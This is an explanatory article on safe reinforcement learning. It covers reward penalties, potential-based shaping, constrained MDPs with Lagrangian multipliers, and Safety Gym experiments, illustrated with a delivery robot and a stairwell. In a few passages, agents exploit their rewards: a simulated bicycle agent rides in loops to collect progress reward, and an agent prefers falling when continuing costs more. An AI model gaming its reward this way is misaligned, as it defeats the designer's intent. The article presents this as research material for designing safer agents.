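# Reward engineering for safe reinforcement learning, and its limits for temporal-logic constraints

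## Reinforcement learning, reward and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from numerical rewards. The agent receives a reward after it acts, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have applied the method to board games, driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. Since the agent learns to maximise reward, an obvious way to make it safe is to build safety into the reward. For example, a designer who does not want a robot to fall down the stairs can subtract points for falling. Reward engineering is the practice of designing or adjusting the reward so that the behaviour that maximises it is the behaviour the designer wants. Whether this makes an agent safe depends on how the rewards add up over time, how the agent learns, and what "safe" means.

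### States, actions and policies

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a recipient on the same floor of an office building, and it can take one of two routes. The short route takes two steps, and on the second the robot passes an open stairwell, where it falls with probability 0.02. The long route takes six steps and stays away from the stairs.

The robot's position is the state, and its available moves are the actions. The 0.02 is a transition probability, the chance of reaching a particular next state given the current state and action. States, actions, a starting state and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

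A policy is the rule that picks the actions, and a run is the resulting sequence of states and actions, which may go on for ever. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives a general definition in which a policy takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action, so it can use memory and randomise. A positional policy looks only at the current state. This is enough to choose between two corridors, but not to follow an instruction such as "visit every office once before returning to any of them", unless the state records which offices the robot has visited.

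### Two ways of adding up reward

The reward function assigns a number to each transition. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, gains 20 for a delivery and loses 500 for a fall, and that either event ends the run. These numbers are slightly simplified from an experiment with a simulated warehouse fork-lift robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020).

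The usual score for a run is its discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the designer picks the discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is therefore multiplied by γᵗ. A policy's value is the expectation of this sum over the runs it may produce.

On the short route, the agent loses 1 point at the first step. The second step brings 19 points with probability 0.98 and −501 with probability 0.02, an average of 8.6, so the route's value is −1 + 8.6γ. On the long route, the agent loses a point at each of six steps and earns 20 at the last, for a value of −(1 + γ + … + γ⁵) + 20γ⁵. With γ = 0.99, the long route is better, by 13.2 to 7.5. With γ = 0.8, the factor in the warehouse experiment, the short route, which passes the stairwell, is better, by 5.9 to 2.9. The long route delivers four steps later, and heavy discounting lowers its value by more than the risk of a fall lowers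 the short route's. Whether the best policy goes near the stairs therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards.

Limit-average reward, the average reward per step over the first t steps as t grows without bound, suits a robot that works indefinitely. Delay carries no penalty under this measure, but neither do isolated events. If a technician picks the robot up after a fall and puts it back to work, a single fall adds −500/t to the average. This term shrinks to zero as t grows, so a robot that falls once and then works perfectly forever has the same limit-average reward as one that never falls. Discounting can also make distant falls count for too little. At γ = 0.99, a fall 500 steps ahead lowers the value at the start by only about 3.3 points, less than four ordinary steps taken now would.

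### Learning by trial and error

If the designer knew every transition probability and every reward, a computer could in principle calculate the best policy for the robot before it moved. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Alur and colleagues set out the standard assumptions, under which the learner knows the set of states, the set of actions and the starting state. To learn the rest, it can only reset the environment to the start or take an action and observe which state follows. The environment may be a simulation or the physical robot in the real corridor. The learner also finds out the rewards one transition at a time.

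Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way, called the learning rate, towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For discounted rewards, the policy that Q-learning produces converges to an optimal one. For limit-average rewards, variants of the algorithm converge under further assumptions about the MDP.

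The learner also has to balance exploitation, taking the action with the best estimate so far, against exploration, trying other actions to find out what they do. A common compromise, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Some exploration is unavoidable, since the usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the learner tries every action in every state again and again, including those that take it past the stairwell in the office building.

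### Safe when finished, and safe while learning

Researchers have defined safety in several ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning broadly, as maximising expected return (its term for discounted reward) in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition allows safety to be required in only one of the two phases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) requires the agent to satisfy a formal safety specification in both.

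A high expected reward is weak evidence of safety, even for a finished policy, so a designer who cares about the worst outcomes has to specify that explicitly. García and Fernández reproduce a three-state example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ. Maximising the expectation selects the first policy, although its worst outcome is 44 + 2γ, compared with 310 + 2γ for the second.

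A designer must also decide how much risk to allow. "Never fall" is the simplest requirement, but in some environments no policy can meet it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. In such cases, a designer may settle for a low probability of harm over a fixed number of steps. The number of steps matters because risk accumulates. A 2 per cent risk of falling per delivery may sound tolerable, but a robot that takes the short route a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of falling at least once.

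Safety during training is a separate problem, because a penalty of any size has no effect on what the robot learns until the first fall. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.2. Until it falls, every trip by the short route ends in a successful delivery. After a few dozen of these, the estimated value of the step past the stairwell is close to 19, and the estimate at the depot is about 17.8 for the short route and 13.2 for the long one. So the algorithm keeps sending the robot past the stairs. The first fall comes, on average, on the fiftieth passage. It lowers the estimate for that step from 19 to −85, but the estimate at the depot changes only on the next trip, so the robot passes the stairwell once more before it switches to the long route.

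The finished policy is then safe because it never uses the short route. But the penalty worked only because the robot fell, and a larger penalty would make the correction sharper, not earlier. If the robot keeps exploring with ε = 0.05, it still picks a route at random on one trip in twenty, which causes an average of one further fall in every 2,000 deliveries.

García and Fernández state, as do Alshiekh and colleagues, that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid all such states without knowledge from outside its own interaction. This knowledge can take many forms. The winning entry in the helicopter-control task of a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition, for example, started from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which indirectly limited the number of crashes.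 Later exploration can still take the agent into states about which the teacher provided no information. A designer who tells the robot in advance where the stairwell is also supplies outside knowledge, and this information prevents the first fall, with or without a penalty.

In the warehouse experiment, Jansen and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learning agent for 300 episodes with a reward that already included the 500-point penalty for collisions. Its average score was −186, and it delivered all the packages in 16 per cent of episodes. The other 84 per cent presumably ended in collisions, since an episode ended only with full delivery or a collision. In their other test, the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent won 4 per cent of its games in the smallest maze. These results show how often an agent can fail while it is learning, but the agents had only a handful of hand-picked inputs and little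 training, so we can't infer what the same penalty would eventually achieve.

How much safety during training matters depends on where the agent trains. A fall in a simulator does no damage, so a designer who trains only in simulation can concentrate on the finished policy, provided that the simulated stairwell resembles the real one. A robot that learns in the building, or keeps learning after delivery, can do real damage when it falls. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that agents in real-life settings must often behave safely during training as well.

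### Three approaches, and three charges against one of them

Könighofer and colleagues sort research on safe reinforcement learning into three categories. In the first, the designer changes the reward, as with the 500 points for a fall. In the second, the designer keeps the reward unchanged and adds a second quantity, called a cost, with a limit on it. The robot then maximises deliveries subject to, say, no more than one expected fall in ten thousand trips. In the third, a separate component called a shield blocks unsafe actions just before the agent takes them, which in the office building means closing the short corridor.

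Changing the reward requires the fewest additions to a learning system, because existing algorithms can use the new reward without modification. Jansen and colleagues, whose own method is a shield, say that most approaches to safe reinforcement learning rely on changing the reward. They also briefly criticize it on three grounds in their review of related work.

They begin by observing that "rewards are specialized for particular environments". From this they infer that reward engineering risks "triggering negative side effects or hiding potential bugs". A negative side effect is a harmful change to the environment that the reward neither encourages nor penalises, such as the robot knocking over a plant on its way to the recipient. They make both criticisms in one sentence and cite one source, a 2014 paper by Sculley, Phillips and colleagues, *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card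 of Technical Debt*.

Jansen and colleagues also write that recent work had shown reward engineering to be "not sufficient to capture temporal logic constraints in general". Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on whole runs, such as "never enter the stairwell" or "return to the charging dock again and again". They cite Hahn, Perez and colleagues, whose 2019 paper *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* deals with requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. The complaints about side effects and bugs concern mistakes that a more careful designer might avoid, but more care would not help if no reward can capture the constraint. Jansen and colleagues do not say whether they mean discounted or limit-average reward, or whether the reward may depend on what happened earlier in the run.

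The same team rewrote the review of related work for a later version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), written for the 2020 International Conference on Concurrency Theory, and left out all three charges. The later version cites the paper by Hahn and colleagues only in a list of "interesting approaches" to safe exploration. The only remaining criticism is a passing remark that using weights to settle the trade-off between safety and performance is often undesirable, and similar to reward engineering.

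## Ways of changing a reward to make behaviour safer

A designer can make a learning agent safer by changing what it maximises. One way is to penalise a bad outcome, for example by subtracting 500 points for falling down the stairs. The designer can also penalise the agent for taking risks, end the run when something goes wrong, reward progress, or replace expected reward with an objective that takes risk into account. These methods affect the optimal policy differently.

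García and Fernández divide methods for safe reinforcement learning into those that change the criterion the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. The first group includes worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives, and a few from finance. A plain penalty has no category of its own, because it changes the reward values but the agent still maximises expected discounted reward.

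### Penalties, charges and early endings

If the designer of the delivery robot removes the penalty for falling but keeps the other rewards, a fall simply ends the run. With γ = 0.99, the short route past the stairwell is then worth 17.4 points and the long route 13.2, so the optimal policy takes the short route. The long route becomes optimal only if the penalty exceeds about 214 points, as the 500-point penalty does.

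The designer could instead subtract 10 points each time the robot passes the stairwell, whether or not it falls. Since 10 points is 2 per cent of 500, each policy has the same expected total reward under this deduction as under the penalty for falling, so the same policies are optimal. But the robot loses points the first time it passes the stairwell under the deduction, and only when it falls under the penalty. If it tries the short route twenty times before settling on the long one, it has a 67 per cent chance of never falling, and so of never receiving the penalty.

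The drawback of penalising a robot for passing near stairs is that the designer has to know where the danger is and roughly how likely a fall is. If the designer overlooks a second stairwell, this penalty offers no protection there, whereas a penalty for falling would still apply. Penalising every time step near the stairs, rather than every passage, also gives a robot that can choose its speed a reason to hurry, which may make a fall more likely.

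Ending the run at a violation sets all later rewards to zero, so its effect depends on what those rewards would have been. A robot that earns 1 point per step indefinitely has a discounted return of 100 points at γ = 0.99, which it forfeits if a fall ends the run. An agent that loses points while it works can get a higher return by ending the run early. Suppose the robot is beside the stairwell, its delivery is 30 steps away, and falling carries no penalty. Completing the delivery is worth −11.1 points, while stepping into the stairwell loses only 1 point, so the optimal policy is to fall. A designer who ends runs at violations therefore needs to make sure continuing is worth more than stopping, or add a penalty that makes up the difference.

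None of these changes to the reward prohibits an unsafe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent trained with penalties may still choose unsafe actions when it has stopped exploring and takes the action it estimates to be best.

### Objectives that take account of risk

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and change how the agent compares the possible totals. The strictest objective of this kind ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. Even with no penalty for falling, the worst outcome on the short route is about −2, because the robot incurs two step penalties and delivers nothing. The long route always earns 13.2 points, so it is optimal, and would remain so even if the chance of a fall on the short route were one in a billion.

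Ignoring probability in this way is also the main weakness of the worst-case objective. With a 500-point penalty and a tiny chance of a fall on both routes, the best policy would be to stand at the depot forever, losing 100 points in total. García and Fernández consider the criterion too restrictive in general. They report that Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning in a simulated cliff world in 2003 and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger proposed a milder version that ignores outcomes less probable than a chosen threshold.

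Other objectives subtract a measure of risk from the expected return. One common choice is E(R) − β Var(R), where R is the discounted total for a run, Var(R) is its variance and β sets how much the variance counts. Without a penalty for falling, the variance on the short route is 7.7, so with β = 0.6 that route scores 12.8 and the long one scores higher. When β is small, Howard and Matheson's exponential objective, β⁻¹ log E(exp(βR)), is approximately E(R) + (β/2) Var(R), so here a negative β makes the agent avoid risk.

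Variance is a poor measure of danger, however. It penalises unexpectedly good results as much as unexpectedly bad ones, and a route on which the robot falls every time has no variance. García and Fernández add that it can understate the risk from rare but severe events. Optimising the mean minus the variance is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, and the exponential objective does not combine easily with Q-learning.

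Risk-sensitive objectives can also produce more caution than the designer wants. Castro and colleagues studied a portfolio problem in which one asset could default. The ordinary objective led to a risky policy with a higher gain than the policy they found by capping the variance. When they used the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of return relative to its variability, the policy almost never invested in the risky asset.

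Geibel and Wysotzki measured risk more directly, as the probability ρ that a run ends in an error state such as a crash. Their objective is E(R) − βρ, where R is the return. They write ρ as the expected sum of a signal that equals 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. If this sum and the return use the same discount factor, the objective equals the ordinary expected return with a penalty of β for entering an error state. Choosing β then means choosing the size of a penalty, and the agent again has to reach error states before it can learn to avoid them.

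### Paying for progress

Learning from penalties alone can take a long time. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. The agent received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and could turn the handlebars or shift the rider's weight. Across 40 agents, learning to stay upright for 1,000 seconds took an average of about 500 falls. An advantage of this method is that the designer needs to know only which outcomes are bad, not how to ride.

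Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then set the agent the harder task of balancing and riding to a goal. An agent that has only just learned to balance may ride for a very long time before it reaches a distant goal by chance, so a reward on arrival gives it little to learn from. They also rewarded progress towards the goal, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward repeatedly. They eventually solved the combined task.

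Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for riding away. Ignoring discounting, riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points for progress. Riding in a circle 20 metres across takes the bicycle 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres further away, so each lap earns 20 points. After six laps, the agent has earned 120 points for progress, more than it would have earned by riding to the goal. The bonus was meant to help the agent learn the task, but it has changed which behaviour earns the most reward.

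### Shaping that leaves the optimum unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers for states that seem more promising. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a state of sufficiently higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

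(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

The total shaping reward depends only on where the run starts, so from any given starting state, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The optimal value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Because the same amount is subtracted for every action in s, the best action remains the best. For runs that end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the total and favours some endings over others.

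In the bicycle example, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal, with riding confined to a bounded area. An endless circle and a straight ride from the same starting point then earn the same discounted total from shaping. Only the straight ride also earns the original reward for reaching the goal, so circling has no advantage.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Suppose the designer must choose the extra reward without knowing the transition probabilities or the original reward. Unless the extra reward has the potential-based form, some environment and original reward exist for which every policy that is optimal after the change was suboptimal before it. They prove this by comparing two paths from a state to the same resting state, one direct and the other through an intermediate state. If the extra reward favours one path by 2 points, the original reward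 can favour the other by 1, so the change reverses which path is better. An extra reward that never favours one such path over another has the potential-based form.

The converse concerns the worst case, so in a particular task a change that is not potential-based may still leave the optimal policy unchanged. A 100-point penalty for falling is not potential-based, but it lowers the value of the robot's short route only from 17.4 to 15.4, so that route remains optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

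### Why shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe

Potential-based shaping is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best, but this also means it can't correct an unsafe task. Suppose the designer omits the penalty for falling and tries to keep the robot away from the stairwell by giving the position beside it a potential of −100. All other positions, and both ways of ending a run, have potential zero. The robot loses 99 points when it reaches that position and gains 100 at the next step, which discounting reduces to 99 at the depot. The two amounts cancel, even if the next step is a fall. The short route therefore remains the better one, at 17.4 points to the long route's 13.2.

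The designer could stop a fall from returning the points deducted earlier by giving the fallen state a potential of −100 as well. Shaping would then add 1 point for a fall and 100 for a delivery. This is equivalent to an ordinary 99-point penalty for falling, and the guarantee no longer applies because a final state now has a nonzero potential.

Any reward change that replaces an unsafe optimum with a safe one must change how some policies rank, and in that sense it alters the task. The designer wants this if the original reward left out the harm. But the theorem then does not guarantee that the rest of the behaviour stays as intended, so the designer has to check the new optimum by other means.

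*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) modifies non-negative rewards so that an ordinary learner, which ignores the safety constraint, finds an optimal safe policy. In runtime assurance, a switch hands control from an untrusted controller to a safe backup when necessary. The paper calls its modification "reward shaping", and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses "shaping" for reward engineering in general. Whether shaping makes an agent safe, or leaves the optimum unchanged, can therefore depend on which sense of the word is meant.

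Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn a task whose optimum is already safe. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only penalty is for a crash, the learner can't tell that an upright pole is better than a tilted one until the effect of a crash has spread back through its estimates. A potential that falls as the pole tilts provides this information much sooner. According to the slides, a badly chosen potential can also slow learning and waste exploration, although the optimal policy stays the same.

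### Shaping alongside a shield

Den Hengst and colleagues use a shield to enforce the safety rules and potential-based shaping to help the agent learn within them. They call the algorithm "planning for potential". Blocking actions can make a task harder to learn, because obeying a rule often takes extra steps. For example, a system that recommends financial products may have to establish a customer's objectives before it recommends anything.

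The shield needs a simplified model of the environment from which a program can work out the safe moves. *Planning for potential* uses the same model to find the smallest number of safe moves from each state to the goal. A state's potential is the number of moves closer to the goal it is than the starting state, multiplied by a constant c. The agent therefore receives a bonus for getting closer to the goal by a permitted path. If the designer has described the goal wrongly, the bonus may be unhelpful, but it does not change which of the policies allowed by the shield is best.

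Den Hengst and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated conversation in which an agent recommends banking products. The agent had 38 possible actions and received a description of the conversation as 136 yes-or-no entries. It lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 at the end if it had provided the right information. The researchers took the safety rules from a real regulatory document and formalised them with two experts in the field. They trained five agents per method, each on 30,000 conversations.

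The agents with a shield but no shaping never learned the task, with an accuracy of 0.00. With both a shield and shaping, accuracy was comparable to that of agents with no safety restrictions. All the agents without a shield broke the rules, even those that received the shaping reward. In a much smaller grid world, agents without shaping also eventually reached optimal behaviour, and shaping only sped up their learning. The customers were simulated and there were only five agents per method, but the violations are what one would expect from the theorem when the original reward gives agents no reason to obey the rules.

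The theorem describes the optimal policy, which an agent with limited experience may not find. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a shielding method with a recovery mechanism, tests two kinds of shaping in a small grid world and describes both as potential-based. One is an automated scheme designed for reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory of past events. The other builds on cycle experience replay, an existing technique. With the paper's own learning algorithm, automated shaping made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while cycle-based shaping led to the optimal one. The difference was larger with a comparison algorithm, QL-λ. Cycle-based shaping improved both safety and task performance, but with automated shaping the agent learned the safest policy available, which earned no reward.

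## How large a safety penalty must be

The delivery robot's long route is optimal only if the penalty for falling exceeds about 214 points. To calculate that figure, the designer has to know how likely a fall is and how much reward the robot gives up by taking the long route. Often nobody knows either number before training. The designer could instead state how many falls are acceptable and let an algorithm find a penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

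### A limit on expected cost

The usual model for this is the constrained MDP, with a reward function R and a cost function C, which might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

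The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. Maximising the Lagrangian therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward R − λC, which deducts λ points per unit of cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

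Altman (1998) studied this Lagrangian together with a related linear programme, and his 1999 textbook on constrained MDPs became the standard reference. The programme's variables are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, so the best permitted policy can be computed efficiently if the transition probabilities are known.

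In a finite MDP where some policy meets the limit, linear programming duality guarantees that there is a multiplier λ* at which the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the highest reward any permitted policy can earn. The best permitted policy attains this maximum, but other policies may too, including some that break the limit.

### Two routes and one failure in ten

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes on every trip. It earns 1 point on the safe route, which never fails. It earns 2 points on the risky route, which fails with probability 0.2. The designer accepts failures on at most one trip in ten.

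If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, it earns 1 + p points per trip on average and fails with probability 0.2p. The limit caps p at 0.5, so the best permitted policy takes the risky route with probability 0.5 and earns 1.5 points per trip on average.

If a penalty of λ points per failure replaces the limit, the safe route is still worth 1 point and the risky route is worth 2 − 0.2λ. If λ is below 5, the robot always takes the risky route and fails twice as often as the designer allows. If λ is above 5, it always takes the safe route and gives up a third of the reward it could have earned within the limit. At exactly 5, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 1 point, so a robot maximising the penalised reward has no reason to prefer the fair coin to the risky route. Adding back λd, which is 0.5, gives 1.5, the reward of the best permitted policy. The multiplier therefore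 recovers the best policy's value without identifying the policy.

The switching point is the extra reward on the risky route divided by the extra probability of failure, so it changes when either does. If the reward on the risky route rises to 3 points, the switching point rises to 10. A penalty of 6 used to keep the robot on the safe route, but the risky route is now worth 1.8 points after the penalty, so the robot takes it every time. The limit of one failure in ten does not need to change, because it still allows the robot to take the risky route on half its trips.

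A penalty can also become too large. If a new handrail halves the risk to 0.1, the robot could take the risky route on every trip and still meet the limit. With a penalty of 12, it would still avoid that route, which would be worth only 0.8 points.

### What a fixed penalty can achieve

A policy that maximises R − λC earns the most reward possible without exceeding its own expected cost, because any policy with more reward and no more cost would have a higher penalised reward. In the two-route example, setting λ to 2 therefore solves the constrained problem with a cost limit of 0.2, and setting it to 6 solves the one with a limit of zero. No value of λ singles out the best policy for a limit between 0 and 0.2.

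The designer may not want a robot that chooses at random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation in applications such as autonomous driving. Without randomisation, the best permitted policy in the two-route example is to take the safe route every time, and any penalty above 5 makes that policy optimal.

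But this does not make fixed penalties work in general. Suppose a third route earns 1.3 points and fails with probability 0.1. It meets the limit and earns more than the safe route, so it is the best permitted choice for a robot that cannot randomise. But it beats the safe route only if λ is below 3, and the risky route only if λ is above 7, so no value of λ makes it the best choice. Ruling out randomisation also makes the constrained problem harder to solve. Szepesvári explains that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

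If the designer allows randomisation, some optimal policy for a finite constrained MDP randomises in no more states than there are constraints. With a single limit on falls, for example, the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

When a safety limit applies to an average over runs, the best action in one state can depend on how often runs begin in another, as Szepesvári shows with a two-state example. An agent on the left can stay there for no reward or move right for 1 point. Moving right also subtracts 1 from a second total, which must average at least zero across runs, while a run that begins on the right adds 1 to that total. If every run begins on the left, the agent must always stay. If a quarter begin on the right, the best policy moves right a third of the time, because the surplus from those runs offsets the violations in the others. A limit on expected cost therefore allows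 more harm in some situations in exchange for less in others.

If the limit is zero and some policy never fails, a large enough fixed penalty works in any given finite MDP, but how large it must be depends on the environment. In the two-route example, a risky route that fails once in a thousand trips requires a penalty above 1,000, and discounting raises this threshold when violations come late. Without a lower bound on the probability of failure, the designer cannot be certain that any chosen penalty is large enough.

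### Adjusting the penalty during training

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs avoid choosing λ in advance. They train the policy on R − λC for a while, estimate its expected cost, and then apply the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

In the two-route example, suppose λ starts at zero, η is 4, and the robot always takes the better route for the current λ. It begins on the risky route and exceeds the limit by 0.1, so each update adds 0.4 to λ. After 13 updates, λ reaches 5.2 and the robot switches to the safe route. Its failure rate is now 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls to 4.8 and the robot switches back. It then alternates forever. The average failure rate approaches 0.1 and the average reward approaches 1.5, but the policy at any moment is either too risky or too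 cautious.

Szepesvári demonstrates the same problem in a simulation with one state and two actions. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy settled on the correct mixture of the two actions. With the speeds reversed, it kept swinging between them. He observes that nearly all the two-speed papers on learning in constrained MDPs changed the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, although he had not seen a complete analysis of the reverse either. In response to this oscillation, Ding, Wei and colleagues later developed two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed.

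In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, so λ can remain high after the agent has returned below the limit, or low after a new violation has begun. They damped the oscillation by adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. Formally, the ordinary update and the 2020 version are both special cases of this method.

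An adaptive penalty can also grow without bound if the agent cannot meet the limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested this by requiring a simulated game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The penalty multiplier kept rising until learning broke down and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that their sum with the main reward's weight was always 1.

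### Experiments with penalties and limits

The best-known test of these methods came with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety limits while training. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), objects to fixed penalties on two grounds. A designer cannot work out the correct penalty for a safety requirement before running the algorithm, and even a penalty that makes the final policy safe does not account for safety during training. The paper also notes that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing unsafe behaviour further brings no useful benefit. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for greater caution.

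Their benchmark has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels. The robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding things such as dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode. Each unsafe step counts as 1, and the constrained algorithms have to keep the expected total per episode below a limit.

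Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on the reward alone, and then with an adaptive penalty. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty coefficient at every update. The results below are averages over three training runs per environment, relative to ordinary PPO. Excess cost is how far the final policy exceeded the limit, while the cost rate counts unsafe steps over all of training.

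| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The adaptive penalties nearly eliminated the excess cost, but the agents earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. During training, they still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as ordinary PPO. The unconstrained agents received no penalty, so we can't tell from these results whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done as well.

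Roy and colleagues tested fixed penalties on an agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

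Roy and colleagues then gave the agents explicit limits and let the algorithm adjust the multipliers. The agents could meet each of five requirements separately and still reach the goal. With all five at once, they met the requirements but failed to learn the main task. Adding a further requirement, that the agents reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, solved this, and the agents then met every requirement. In a larger game world, the method handled four requirements after up to 50 million training steps.

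These experiments support using limits to specify what the designer wants, since a limit such as "99 per cent of the time" is easier to choose than a weight. They are weaker evidence that agents learn better with adaptive penalties. The agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps, more than three times as long as those in the grid search, and needed the extra requirement to succeed. A finer search around the two successful combinations might also have found more that worked.

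Comparisons in Safety Gym also depend on how strict the cost limit is. *ROSARL* (2023) replaced the reward with a penalty whenever the agent was in an unsafe state, and compared this method with CPO and an adaptive version of TRPO. In one of the original environments, agents trained with the penalty explored more safely than those trained with the other two algorithms, but struggled to earn reward while avoiding unsafe states. The other two algorithms had a cost limit of 25, so their training gave no incentive to reduce unsafe behaviour as far.

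*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit on safety violations to zero. Methods that adapted the penalty weight λ during training were unstable and could not earn a reasonable reward. The ordinary update rule probably contributed, because it can never lower λ when the limit is zero, as the number of violations cannot be negative. The paper's own method kept λ fixed during training and adjusted it for testing, where it made fewer safety errors.

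Adaptive penalties have since become a standard baseline in Safety Gym and its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Recent work, such as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), mostly concerns how to set and update the multiplier. The 2026 paper on ADRC reports less oscillation and better results than earlier controllers, but only in simulation. Comparing controllers doesn't show how an adaptive penalty compares with a carefully tuned fixed one.

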